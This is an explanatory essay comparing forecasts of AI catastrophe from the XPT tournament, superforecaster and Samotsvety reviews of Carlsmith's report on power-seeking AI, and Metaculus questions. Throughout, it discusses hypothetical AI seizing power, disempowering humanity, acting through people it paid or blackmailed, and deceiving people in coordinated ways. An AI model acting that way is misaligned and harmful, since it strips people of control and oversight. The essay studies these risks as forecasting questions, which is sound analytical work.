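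The disagreement was about what would happen afterwards. One question was when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding the future, with as much power over people as people have over other species. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics, three of whom said it would never happen.

Sceptics explained those extra four centuries by pointing to self-driving cars, where the last few difficult situations have taken far longer to solve than the first easy ones. They also thought that robots would lag behind software, and that an AI would need physical abilities to gather power in the physical world. They gave a 20% chance that by 2100 people would have developed powerful AI but not deployed it widely, compared with the concerned group's 4%. The concerned participants replied that an AI could act through people it had paid or blackmailed, and that human-level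 AI would speed up research on its successors.

Their other large disagreement was about an AI's motives. Sceptics thought an AI could have almost any goal and that few goals would require killing everyone. The concerned group thought many different goals would give an AI reason to gather resources and stop people from interfering (known as instrumental convergence). On this view, human extinction could be a side effect of an AI pursuing something else. The concerned group's median probability that AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100 was 12%, compared with 0.02% for the sceptics.

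A participant suggested asking about a wider range of bad outcomes over a longer period. The new list included extinction caused by AI, a halving of the population, and a fall in average human wellbeing below 4 on a ten-point scale. The table gives the median probability, for each period, that at least one of these happens.

| Period | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
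| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| None of these by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

Over the thousand years, the sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI at 30% and the concerned group put it at 40%. The sceptics' figures for the three periods add up to nearly 40%, but medians for separate periods don't have to add up to the median for the total. Rosenberg and colleagues describe the sceptics' probability as spread more evenly over time. But the sceptics' figures come to about 0.1% per year in this century and the next, and about 0.02% per year after that, so they too saw these two centuries as the most dangerous.

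This partial agreement means that many of the sceptics were not dismissing AI risk, and several called their own forecasts worryingly high. But the two groups may have had different disasters in mind. Going by the medians, extinction before 2100 made up less than 1% of the total probability the sceptics gave to the listed outcomes, compared with more than 40% for the concerned group. People who expect the same overall risk may want quite different precautions depending on whether they fear extinction or misery.

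### Different worldviews

The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, which makes a sudden end to humanity unlikely. The concerned group tended to start from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. If that comparison is right, humanity is in danger as soon as AI becomes much more capable than people.

The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while sceptics wanted demonstrations. Readers of the Institute's summary disagreed about how to interpret this. One doubted that it reflected a difference in worldview, since the concerned participants might trust such arguments only when the subject was AI. Another thought they had to rely on such arguments, because anyone predicting a break with the past needs a theory of why the future will be different. A third accepted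 this but thought it was no defence, because long arguments about the future often turn out wrong. This reader also considered it a bad sign that the argument about AI had failed to persuade people selected for good judgement.

The third reader has a point, though a record of accuracy on short-range questions is weak evidence of skill at judging unprecedented events.

Another criticism is about the method. *all forecasting is conditional forecasting*, a LessWrong post, describes the study as comparing which events matter most to whom, and argues that people who disagree often see the world differently. A shared list of yes-or-no questions works best when both sides would divide the future into the same events. A sceptic who imagines AI as a tool may find a question about its goals almost meaningless, and will then report that the answer wouldn't change their forecast.

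### Turning experts' scenarios into questions

In a second project, from May 2022 to October 2023, the Institute interviewed experts to find informative questions. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) defines a conditional tree as a simplified diagram of events leading to an outcome, in which each event makes the next more or less likely.

The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees first gave their probability that AI would cause extinction by 2100, using the XPT's threshold of 5,000 survivors. They then described a plausible path to that outcome, usually with one warning sign at each of three dates. Each sign had to be at least 10% likely, either outright or assuming the previous sign had appeared. Interviewees also said how much each sign would change their estimate, and could win $1,000 if one of their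 signs became one of the best questions.

The Institute's staff then turned the signs into questions that someone could resolve. One expert imagined AI excluding many people from an important part of public life, followed by an inadequate response. The resulting question resolves yes if, by 2030, AI systems in any country do at least one of several things, such as cutting off 1% of the population from their money for a year or keeping 5% of voting-age citizens out of a national election. This version is much easier to check, but it no longer requires an inadequate response.

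The interviews produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters, who had all taken part in the adversarial collaboration, spent about a minute on each. The researchers used those answers, along with guesses from colleagues about what experts would say, to pick the questions for a longer survey. They later had the superforecasters rate ten popular AI questions, mostly from the platforms Metaculus and Manifold Markets. The table shows the top five from each source, with each question's average share of the maximum value of information.

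| From the interviews | Share | From forecasting platforms | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response doesn't reduce the risk | 6.34% | OpenAI's Superalignment project succeeds | 0.28% |
| AI shuts many people out of banking, voting or similar activities | 3.55% | An AI passes the Turing test set in a well-known bet | 0.27% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 1.68% | Emulation of a human brain | 0.23% |
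| Developers shut down an expensive AI for seeking power | 1.59% | Machines match human intelligence by 2040 | 0.14% |
| Experts consider extinction-level pathogens feasible and affordable | 1.37% | Restrictions on computing power | 0.13% |

Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative (p = 0.025). Among questions resolving later, those from the interviews were 11 times as informative, but that result wasn't statistically significant.

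Two of the highest scores depend heavily on one person each. On the question about banking and voting, one superforecaster gave the event a 0.5% chance but would have raised their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. That answer scored 25% of the maximum, while the other seven answers averaged about 0.5%. Without that answer, the advantage of the 2030 questions would fall from about nine times to six or seven times, which is still large.

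A better reason for caution is that the researchers filtered the interview questions for informativeness but chose the platform questions for popularity. As a check on the filter, they included two interview questions picked at random from the bottom half of the ranking. These scored 0.26% and 0.02%, an average of 0.14%, compared with an average of about 0.12% for the ten platform questions. Two questions are too few to be sure, but the filtering may have contributed as much as the interviews. If so, a forecasting platform could get much of the benefit with little effort by asking its users to rate the questions it already has.

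McCaslin and colleagues also surveyed 11 concerned experts, each of whom rated only a few questions. The most informative question for these experts was whether anyone would have built an aligned AGI by 2070. It scored almost 15% of the maximum for them but only 0.4% for the superforecasters. If nobody had built one, the superforecasters would on average become slightly less worried, perhaps because they would take this as a sign that AGI didn't exist at all. As in the adversarial collaboration, the sceptical side focused more on concrete harm and the concerned side more on alignment.

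Seven of the superforecasters then gave forecasts for every combination of answers to four of the best questions. Their average estimate of extinction risk would rise to 10.7 times its current level if all four turned out badly, and fall to 0.3 times that level if none did. Combinations of events can move sceptics further than most single events do. Their starting average had risen from 0.25% in the main survey to 0.94%, mostly because one person had gone from 1% to 4.2%.

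People find these questions hard. Many of the superforecasters' first answers were impossible because they gave the crux and extinction a higher chance of both happening than they gave extinction of happening at all. For example, someone who puts extinction at 1% can't also give a crux a 20% chance and extinction a 10% chance if the crux happens, because those two answers imply at least a 2% chance of extinction. The survey software caught these errors and asked for corrections, but a coherent answer can still be inaccurate. The first real test will come when the earliest questions resolve and the forecasters can say whether they changed their minds as much as they had predicted. The Institute has also put four of the most informative questions in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), where anyone can forecast each one and how its answer would affect the risk of extinction.

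### Language models and human-caused epidemics

In a third study, the condition was an AI capability that arrived much sooner than most of the forecasters expected. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, published in July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters about the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people.

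The median expert put that risk at 0.3% a year. The figure rose to 1.5% on the assumption that a language model could match a team of leading virologists on a test of practical problem-solving in the laboratory. It fell back to 0.4% with safeguards on the models and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material. If each rate stayed constant for ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 3% at the original rate, 14% with the new capability, and 4% with the capability and the safeguards.

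Most of the experts expected language models to reach this level after 2030. But the Institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested OpenAI's o3 model against a team of virologists and found that it had apparently reached this level by April 2025. XPT participants made the same kind of mistake about mathematics benchmarks, but these experts had already said how much the capability would raise the risk.

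The 1.5% figure may not be the experts' current estimate of the risk. They gave it while imagining a world several years away, and some may have pictured a model far more useful in practice than its test score required. Answering questions about laboratory problems is also easier than guiding an inexperienced person through real work. An expert who learned that a model had passed the test in 2025 could reasonably decide that the test was easier than they had thought, and raise their estimate by less than they had said they would. The Institute could find out by asking the same experts again.

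The forecasts about safeguards are more directly useful to governments than most of the cruxes in the other two studies, because they concern measures a government could adopt. The experts expected those measures to remove more than 90% of the added risk, but nobody has measured their effect. The 1.5% can't be compared with the tournament's figures for AI, because an AI catastrophe as the XPT defined it would kill at least 8,000 times as many people as the outcome in this study.

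## Forecasts by small teams of proven forecasters

In 2022, two groups with strong forecasting records worked through Joseph Carlsmith's long report on AI risk, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* Superforecasters who reviewed it for Good Judgment gave a 1% chance of catastrophe by 2070. Samotsvety, which discussed it section by section over a few weekly meetings, gave a 25% chance of AI takeover by 2100. The estimates are for different events, but both groups had considered the case for concern, so the gap is hard to explain by one group's unfamiliarity with it.

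### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith used the term APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) for AI systems that have advanced abilities, make plans, and understand their situation well enough to see how power could help them. He worried that such systems would try to gain or keep power when their designers had not intended them to.

He split the path to catastrophe into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones were true. The table shows his original answers next to the superforecasters' medians.

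| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters, September 2022 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines: building APS systems becomes possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty: safe ones are much harder to build than power-seeking ones that look attractive to deploy | 40% | 50% | 58% |
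| High-impact failures: some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment: this grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe: that loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Overall probability by 2070 | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

Carlsmith's overall figure is the product of his six answers:

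0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

He later raised it to over 10%, which the online explainer *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* gives as his final estimate. The change is smaller than it seems, because he had already written in the report that his central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

### Where the superforecasters disagreed

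The Future Fund, the grantmaking arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, proposed the review in 2022. After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy took over the funding through a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment. Carlsmith worked for Open Philanthropy, so the funder had some stake in the result, though the review's estimate was well below his.

According to Carlsmith's page of responses to the report, *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, 21 superforecasters took part, ten of whom Good Judgment classed as AI experts. All 21 worked alone in September 2022. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where they could challenge each other, and more superforecasters added their own forecasts. The May 2023 column gives the medians of everyone's last forecasts, so part of the change since September may come from the newcomers.

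By May, the superforecasters gave the first half of the argument a higher probability than Carlsmith did. Their medians for timelines, incentives and alignment difficulty multiply to 42%, twice his 21%. Their medians for high-impact failures, disempowerment and catastrophe multiply to 0.5%, while his estimates multiply to 25%, about fifty times as much. They differed most on disempowerment, which he considered eight times as likely as they did. They mostly accepted that people would build powerful AI systems and have trouble aligning them, but thought it very unlikely that those systems would end up in charge.

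Anyone who holds that combination of views must expect people to stop the damage in time. Several researchers who had reviewed the report earlier explained how. Leopold Aschenbrenner thought correction would be fairly easy unless AI improved very abruptly or many systems deceived people in a coordinated way for a long time. He pointed out that there would be many AI systems, and that defenders could use cybersecurity, control of computing power and AI of their own. An anonymous software engineer, who put the probability of high-impact failures at only 10%, expected early warnings and feedback to prevent them. David Thorstad, a philosopher, doubted that a loss of power would be permanent and put the probability of disempowerment at 0.5%.

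Reviewers with high estimates doubted that the warnings would come or that governments would use them well. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose overall figure was 65%, saw many ways the world might get no suitable warning. Nate Soares, whose figure was over 77%, thought only a narrow range of abilities would allow an AI system to do great damage while people could still correct it, and that people would respond badly even then. This dispute is as much about institutions and power as about AI, and superforecasters' experience with world affairs is probably more relevant to this premise than to any other.

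The superforecasters' record doesn't help in judging the catastrophe premise, that it would be terrible for humans to lose power permanently. Aschenbrenner thought that the values of uncontrolled AI systems might be only slightly off, or even better than ours, and Christian Tarsney thought it plausible that in some of these scenarios humans ought to have handed over power anyway. Carlsmith regarded the superforecasters' 40% for this premise as largely an ethical judgment and saw little reason to defer to it.

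Good Judgment also asked about AGI. The median superforecaster gave it a 12% chance of existing by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. If AGI exists by 2070, they gave a 6% chance that loss of control over it would cause extinction or drastically curtail humanity's potential by 2200. Giving APS systems 80% by 2070 and AGI only 40% is odd. Both answers can be right because the definitions differ, but Carlsmith questioned whether they differ enough to justify the gap.

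The AI experts among these forecasters were no more worried than the others. In September, the ten AI experts had a median overall estimate of about 0.15%, compared with 0.35% for the eight others who gave a plain number. The groups are too small for the order to mean much, but there is no sign of the gap found in the XPT, where the AI experts' estimate was eight times the superforecasters'. That makes it a little less likely that technical knowledge alone produced the XPT's gap.

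Carlsmith lowered his estimate a little in response to the superforecasters' forecasts. He reasoned that their lower numbers had to make him less worried, since higher ones would have made him more so. He did not move further because their written arguments had not persuaded him, he was unsure how much to trust their bare numbers on long-range questions, and he had already assumed that many thoughtful people would disagree with him.

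### Does multiplying premises push the answer down?

Critics worry that small understatements compound over a long chain of premises, a problem they call the multiple-stage fallacy. Assigning 80% to each of six steps gives 26% overall, while assigning 95% to each gives 74%. Soares argued that people avoid very high probabilities because such numbers seem overconfident, so a long enough chain makes almost any conclusion look unlikely.

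The usual reply is that each premise is conditional on the ones before it. The probability that all six are true is the probability of the timelines premise, times the probability of the incentives premise given the timelines premise, and so on. This calculation is correct for any number of premises, so any bias must come from people failing to imagine the earlier premises as true before they judge the next one.

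It is easy to underestimate a risk when multiplying the probabilities of its steps, because each probability should assume that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose the world is equally likely to turn out careful or careless about AI. In a careless world, high-impact failures have an 80% chance of happening and then an 80% chance of leading to disempowerment. In a careful world, both chances are 10%. A forecaster who judges each step separately will say 45% for each and multiply them to get about 20%. But if the failures have happened, the world is probably a careless one, so the chance of disempowerment should rise to about 72%, which makes the correct product 32.5%.

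Eli Lifland, one of Samotsvety's founders, complained instead that the report frames the task as avoiding a catastrophe. Players of strategy board games often think about which positions would nearly guarantee a win, and Lifland thought people should approach AI the same way. They would ask how likely the world is to reach a state in which nobody will deploy a system that disempowers humanity, but Carlsmith's premises encourage readers to picture one particular system and ask whether it would take over. If dozens of companies and governments can build such systems, every one of those systems has to be safe, and the premises may deserve much higher probabilities than readers are comfortable giving.

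Carlsmith agreed that reaching such a state was important. But he thought forecasting the chance of a good future would involve too many other factors, such as people misusing AI that works as intended, or disasters unrelated to AI. Lifland partly agreed, but replied that even for obvious catastrophes, it helps to know which states would be stable.

Estimating the premises separately doesn't always produce a low number. Lifland's own answers multiply to 30%, and the reviewers' overall figures ran from 0.00002% to over 77%. The answers from September 2022 also allow a rough check for bias, because the superforecasters gave an overall probability as well as the six separate ones. Carlsmith had added a survey question asking whether their direct estimate differed from the product. Of the 17 who answered everything with a single number, 12 gave an overall probability close to their product, four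 gave a higher one and one a lower one. Two of the gaps were very large, with one superforecaster's six answers multiplying to 0.007% against an overall figure of 5%, and another's to 0.4% against 15%.

The direction fits the critics' claim, but five people is a very small sample, and those two may have misread a premise. The 12 whose numbers matched are weak evidence either way, since most of them probably calculated their overall figure by multiplying.

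The product covers only one route to disaster. Lifland put the chance of any existential catastrophe caused by AI at 35–40%, partly because he thought people might deploy dangerous systems even if they did not look attractive. An anonymous reviewer complained that the framework left out the links between human misuse and misaligned AI. As an estimate of the total risk from AI, Carlsmith's 5% was therefore a lower bound.

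### Why the medians don't multiply

Multiplying a group's median answers can give a badly misleading result even if each member is consistent. For example, three forecasters might estimate the probabilities of two premises. The first gives 80% and 10%, the second 10% and 80%, and the third 50% and 50%. Their products are 8%, 8% and 25%, so the median forecast for the outcome is 8%. But the median for each premise is 50%, and those medians multiply to 25%. If the third forecaster gives 10% and 10% instead, the medians multiply to 1%, while the median forecast for the outcome is still 8%.

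Both errors occur in Good Judgment's data. In September 2022 the six medians multiplied to 0.9%, but among the 20 superforecasters who gave a number for every premise, the median of the individual products was about 0.14%, roughly a sixth of that. In May 2023 the medians multiplied to 0.2%, but the median overall estimate was 1%. The median overall estimate had tripled over the winter, so a reader who multiplied the medians would wrongly conclude that the superforecasters had become much less worried. The 1% is the better summary because it is the middle forecaster's estimate for the catastrophe itself.

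The individual products from September are also extremely skewed. Their mean is 1.5%, about ten times their median, and two people account for 80% of it. Multiplying answers tends to produce this skew, because one low answer is enough to make a product tiny.

Froolow's essay *Dissolving AI Risk*, an entry for a Future Fund prize, examines this kind of lopsidedness by generating many synthetic forecasts from survey answers on each step. Its results give a 33% chance that we live in a world where the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI is below 1%, and a 7.6% chance that we live in one where it is above 35%. The essay's headline figure is the geometric mean of the odds, 1.6%, while the arithmetic mean is 9.65%.

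A reader who worked at the FTX Foundation objected that the lower figure was the wrong one to act on. If you are equally likely to be in a world where a bet has a 1% chance of winning and one where it has a 49% chance, you should treat your chance as 25% and accept a bet that pays $80 if you win and costs $20 if you lose. If you used the geometric mean of the odds, which gives about 9%, you would wrongly refuse. Froolow defended the 1.6% only mildly, and argued that any single average hides what matters most, how the risk is spread across possible worlds.

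The reader was right about the bet, but the essay's broader point still holds. If most of the danger lies in a few very dangerous worlds, finding out whether we are in one of them could be very valuable. However, the spread in a survey is a range of opinions, and it shows how dangerous the world might be only to the extent that people disagree about something evidence could eventually settle.

### Samotsvety's forecasts of September 2022

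Samotsvety published its figures after two requests. Peter Wildeford, a reader of Lifland's review of *What We Owe the Future*, asked for the group's numbers on AI timelines and takeover, and the FTX Foundation asked three questions about AGI. Eleven members answered. Lifland combined their forecasts by dropping the highest and lowest answer to each question and taking the geometric mean of the remaining odds. He also calculated a separate figure for the five members who had not been highly engaged in effective altruism before joining Samotsvety.

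| Question | All 11 | The five | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takeover by 2100, barring a catastrophe before APS systems exist | 25% | 14% | 3–91.5% |
| Transformative AI by 2100, barring an earlier catastrophe | 81% | 86% | 45–99.5% |
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 26% | 10–70% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 77% | 45–80% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 38% | 23% | 4–98% |

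The five thought transformative AI by 2100 was slightly more likely than the whole group did, but they thought takeover was much less likely. For the combined figure to be 25%, the other six must have put the chance of takeover at roughly one in three. Like the disagreement between Carlsmith and the superforecasters, this one is mostly about what happens once powerful AI exists.

The group's membership is a reason for caution. It recruited mainly people with excellent records on public forecasting sites, but it also added some strong forecasters through social connections, which Lifland acknowledges tilted it towards effective altruism. The separate figure for the five partly addresses this, but they too had chosen to join the group and taken part in its discussions. The forecasters also had no time to write rationales for the post, so outsiders could not check the reasoning behind a forecast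 of 3% or of 91.5%.

When asked about those wide ranges, Lifland said they were common on questions this hard, and that a narrow range would have made him worry that people were copying each other. His own estimate for takeover was 35%, and he thought further reflection could move it to between 10% and 90%. He gave Samotsvety's aggregate more weight than a superforecaster aggregate, but admitted he was biased. A superforecaster commenting on the post mostly agreed, saying that superforecasters have little incentive to study every question deeply. The commenter also noted that Samotsvety was less diverse than Good Judgment and combined forecasts with a less sophisticated method.

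### Possible precursors of catastrophe

In October 2024, seven members of Samotsvety estimated the chance that each of several causes would directly kill more than a million people in at least one of the next ten years, a threshold far short of extinction. Their aggregate forecasts were about 10% for AI, 23% for war, 22% for a natural pandemic, 2.2% for biological weapons and 21% for "the unexpected", meaning anything not on the list.

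These figures can't simply be added up, because an event counts under every cause that applies. If someone used a biological weapon invented by AI in a third world war, the event would count three times.

The six individual answers on AI were 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. This time the group took the geometric mean of the odds without dropping the extremes. The old rule would have given 11%, so the change made little difference, but an arithmetic mean would have given 17%. One forecaster gave artificial superintelligence a 40% chance of arriving within ten years, and put the chance of a million deaths at 70% if it does and 20% if it doesn't, which implies an overall chance of 40%. Another said their estimate swung between 0.2% and 20%.

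The new question therefore has a low threshold and a broad definition of what counts as caused by AI, but a short deadline. A 10% chance of a million deaths by 2034 neither confirms nor contradicts a 25% chance of takeover by 2100, since most ways of killing a million people would leave humans in control. The new question's main advantage is that its answer will be known by 2034. In May 2026 the post containing these forecasts was still the newest on Samotsvety's blog, so they may not reflect what the group's members think after two more years of AI progress.

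### How far apart are 25% and 0.38%?

Samotsvety's 25% estimate for AI takeover is about 66 times the XPT superforecasters' median of 0.38% for human extinction from AI by 2100. Some takeovers would spare most people, so the true gap in opinion must be smaller than that. The two figures would be consistent if only one takeover in 66 left fewer than 5,000 people alive, but few people who expect a hostile AI to seize the world would think it so unlikely to kill nearly everyone.

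Samotsvety's condition makes little difference. If there were a 5% chance of some other catastrophe before APS systems existed, and that catastrophe made takeover impossible, removing the condition would lower the estimate from 25% to just under 24%. A better comparison of the groups uses questions that are more alike. Everything in this table assumes AGI by 2070.

| Outcome | Forecasters | Probability |
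|---|---|---|
| Human extinction by 2100 | XPT superforecasters | 1% |
| Human extinction by 2200 | XPT superforecasters | 3% |
| Extinction or drastically curtailed potential by 2200, through loss of control | Good Judgment superforecasters | 6% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI | Samotsvety, the five | 23% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI | Samotsvety, all 11 | 38% |

The last three rows cover roughly the same outcome, and their estimates differ by a factor of about six, or four if only the five members are counted, down from the original 66. The broader outcome explains only part of that drop. The superforecasters' estimates also rise when they assume AGI and when the forecast period is a century longer. Moving from extinction to the broader outcome only doubles the figure, and that comparison is between two different groups of superforecasters.

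Some of the remaining gap may reflect different values. If the Good Judgment superforecasters counted only 40% of permanent losses of control as catastrophes, as their answer conditional on such a loss suggests, their 6% could correspond to as much as a 15% chance of losing control. Samotsvety's question also covered every existential catastrophe caused by AI, including those from human misuse. For both reasons, the groups are closer than a fourfold or sixfold gap suggests.

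The two groups still disagree when they consider nearly the same event by the same date. Lifland recalled that when Samotsvety discussed Carlsmith's report, almost all of its forecasters put the probability of disempowerment by 2070 at 5% or higher, and many put it at 10% or higher. The Good Judgment superforecasters' medians for the first five premises multiply to 0.5%. Multiplied medians are unreliable, but dividing the superforecasters' overall 1% by their 40% for the catastrophe premise gives only 2.5%.

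Groups of good forecasters can read the same report and still give estimates that differ by a factor of two to ten or more, so a reader who wants to defer to good forecasters first has to choose which ones. Sempere, a co-founder of Samotsvety, makes this point about his own group in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023). Samotsvety expects more change from AI than the forecasters the Forecasting Research Institute picked for the XPT.

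Choosing forecasters by track record may not solve the problem. Sempere warns that people can build a good record by always predicting no change, as the no-change algorithm did on the XPT's resolved questions. Both groups picked their members partly by track record, so both may include too many people who expect little to change. If so, their estimates of AI risk may be too low, and comparing the groups could not reveal it.

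## Metaculus and other open forecasting platforms

On open platforms such as Metaculus, anyone can sign up and enter a probability, so the figures depend on who takes an interest in each question rather than on an organiser's choice of forecasters. By October 2025, about 1,800 people had forecast whether humans would go extinct before 2100, but only 44 had forecast whether a population that had fallen below 400 million would die out. Because different groups of people answer different questions, the site's forecasts can contradict each other.

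### How Metaculus arrives at a figure

The XPT's forecasts are fixed as of 31 October 2022. On Metaculus, forecasters can revise or withdraw an answer until the question closes, which is in 2100 for most of the questions below. Metaculus's Community Prediction is a median of the current answers that gives recent ones more weight. Metaculus hides it for a while after a question opens so that the first few answers don't influence the rest.

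The median moves easily in a small group. The site gives an example in which three people forecast 80%, 60% and 20%, so the community median is 60%. If the middle forecaster withdraws, the median drops to 50%, even though nobody has changed their mind.

According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the site uses logarithmic scores, averaged over the whole time a question is open, and accepts only probabilities from 0.1% to 99.9% on yes-or-no questions. These limits matter for questions about extinction, though hardly for those about elections. In January 2025 the middle half of the forecasts on human extinction ran from 0.1% to 8%, so about a quarter or more were at the lowest value the site allows. Someone who agreed with the XPT superforecasters' estimate of one in a million for AI extinction by 2030 would have had to enter a number a thousand times as high. The limit hides how low the lowest estimates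 are, but it doesn't distort the median as long as most forecasts are above it.

### The Ragnarök questions

Tamay Besiroglu started the Ragnarök series in October 2018. It covers several possible causes of catastrophe, including nuclear war, climate change, biotechnology and AI. It is a question series rather than a tournament, so it has no prize money or medals. *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (Tamay, 2018), which Besiroglu posted under his first name, is the first question and concerns a fall within any five-year period. The second is whether AI would be the cause of such a catastrophe, and the third is whether an AI catastrophe would cut the population by at least 95%. Multiplying the three answers gives the probability of an AI catastrophe that kills nearly everyone.

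| | October 2024 | Late October 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population falls by at least 10% | 30% | 35% | 35% (from October 2025) |
| AI is the cause, if it does | 37% | 27% | 25% |
| The fall reaches 95%, if AI is the cause | 68% | 30% | 30% |
| Product of the first two: AI catastrophe | 11.1% | 9.5% | 8.8% |
| Product of all three | 7.5% | 2.8% | 2.6% |

The three figures for October 2024 come from a single Metaculus page, and those for October 2025 date from within days of each other. But the first figure in the June 2026 column is about eight months older than the other two.

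The products combine medians from three different crowds, so they aren't any one person's forecast, and they can be far from the median of individual forecasters' products. Forecasters also have little reason to work hard on the later questions, because Metaculus annuls a conditional question, and scores nobody on it, if the condition never comes true. By the October 2025 figures, the third question has about a 90% chance of being annulled.

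Most of the fall in the bottom row comes from the third question. Its median dropped from 68% to 57% by December 2024, while the number of forecasters rose only from 226 to 230. Forecasters disagreed sharply on it. When the median was 50%, *Probability of AI-caused disaster* reported lower and upper quartiles of 15% and 87.5%. With so few forecasts near the middle, a handful of new or revised answers can move the median a long way.

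### A smaller share for AI

The forecast on the second question has fallen more steadily. One copy from October 2024 shows 35%, slightly below the figure in the table, with 368 forecasters. The median was 36.9% in January 2025, 30% in March and 28% in August, when 410 people had answered. In June 2026 it was 25%, and 468 people had answered.

The question measures AI's share of the total risk, so this decline doesn't necessarily mean that forecasters have grown more confident that AI is safe. If they kept the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% but grew more worried about war and pandemics, raising their total from 28% to 40%, AI's share would fall from 36% to 25%. A similar effect may explain part of the decline. In the table, AI's share fell by about a third between October 2024 and June 2026, but the implied probability of an AI catastrophe fell by only about a fifth, because the total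 had risen.

The group of forecasters has also changed. A hundred more people had answered by June 2026 than by October 2024, and the weighting favours recent forecasts, so less worried newcomers could lower the median even if nobody else changed their forecast. Between January and August 2025, the upper quartile fell from 75% to 54%, while the lower quartile fell only from 15% to 13%. Either the most worried forecasters became less sure or more moderate forecasters joined, and the published figures don't show which.

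Forecasters may also have changed how they classify mixed cases, such as a virus that terrorists design with AI's help, which some might count as a biological catastrophe.

### Is the chain consistent with the extinction question?

Metaculus also has a direct question on extinction, *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017), which opened eleven months before the Ragnarök series. In October 2025, the community gave extinction from any cause a 1% chance, while the chain of Ragnarök questions implied a 2.8% chance of a 95% fall in the human population caused by AI alone.

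These figures are compatible, because a 95% fall in population would leave about 400 million people alive. October 2025 copies of Metaculus' *Will extinction occur within 20 years of the human population falling below 400 million* (2021) give a 22% or 29% chance that extinction would follow, both with 44 forecasters. Multiplying 2.8% by those figures gives a 0.6% or 0.8% chance of human extinction by this route. Both results are slightly below the 1% estimate, which also includes other routes, so the difference in definitions is enough to explain the whole gap.

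The 400 million question covers catastrophes from any cause, but AI may be more likely than other causes to kill the survivors, because a hostile AI might hunt them down in a way that a nuclear war would not. If more than 35% of these AI catastrophes ended in extinction, they alone would exceed the 1% estimate for extinction from all causes.

Earlier figures were much harder to reconcile. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reported a 0.3% probability on the extinction question when the Ragnarök series implied a 12.16% chance of a 95% fall in population from any cause. These figures are compatible only if about one such fall in 40 would end in extinction, though the essay treats them as contradictory. If the later figure of 22% for that share is about right, the series implied a 2.7% chance of extinction. Definitions then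 explain a factor of about 4.5 in the fortyfold gap, and inconsistency between the crowds explains the remaining factor of about nine.

By October 2024 the chain gave 7.5% for AI alone, or about 1.7% after the same adjustment, and the extinction question was at 1% the following January. The gap had narrowed, and by October 2025 the figures were no longer necessarily inconsistent. The answer to the third Ragnarök question had fallen and the answer to the extinction question had risen from 0.3%, but nothing suggests that forecasters were trying to reconcile them.

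Comparing questions with nearly matching definitions gives a cleaner test. *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024), part of a set of questions on AI risk, uses the XPT's threshold for extinction. In October 2025 its 76 forecasters gave this a 2% chance, twice the chance that 1,800 people gave to extinction from any cause. Both forecasts could be right only if humanity survived in at least half of the cases where AI reduced it below 5,000 people, or in more than half if anything besides AI could cause extinction. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* cites a review in which the median estimate of the smallest population a species needs to survive in the wild was 4,169, so many groups below 5,000 would probably die out. Most of the difference between the forecasts therefore looks like real inconsistency. People who seek out questions about AI risk are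 probably more worried about AI than people who answer a general question about extinction.

Another set of answers is even less consistent with the 1% estimate for extinction. Forecasters put the existential risk from AGI at 50% if it arrives between 2025 and 2030, 29% in the 2030s, 12% between 2040 and 2060, and 8% between 2060 and 2100. Even the lowest of these is eight times the extinction estimate. An existential catastrophe need not kill everyone, but if AGI arrives this century, the answers are consistent only if at most one in eight such catastrophes does. The proportion would have to be far smaller at the risk levels given for early arrival. In June 2026, the community's median date for the first general AI system was February 2033.

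### What the track record covers

Metaculus has a good record on questions that have resolved. Its *Less Noise, More Truth* reports that the Community Prediction finished in the 99.5th percentile of a large forecasting contest in 2023 and the 97.7th in 2024, and that events the community puts at 70% happen about 70% of the time. The company is describing its own product, but anyone can check the public record.

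In Metaculus's own analysis, the community's Brier score on AI questions was 0.207, worse than its 0.108 on all questions that resolved in 2021 and not much better than the 0.25 that anyone can get by always answering 50%. Some of the difference between the two scores may be because the AI questions were harder, since a crowd can't score well on events whose probability really is close to 50%.

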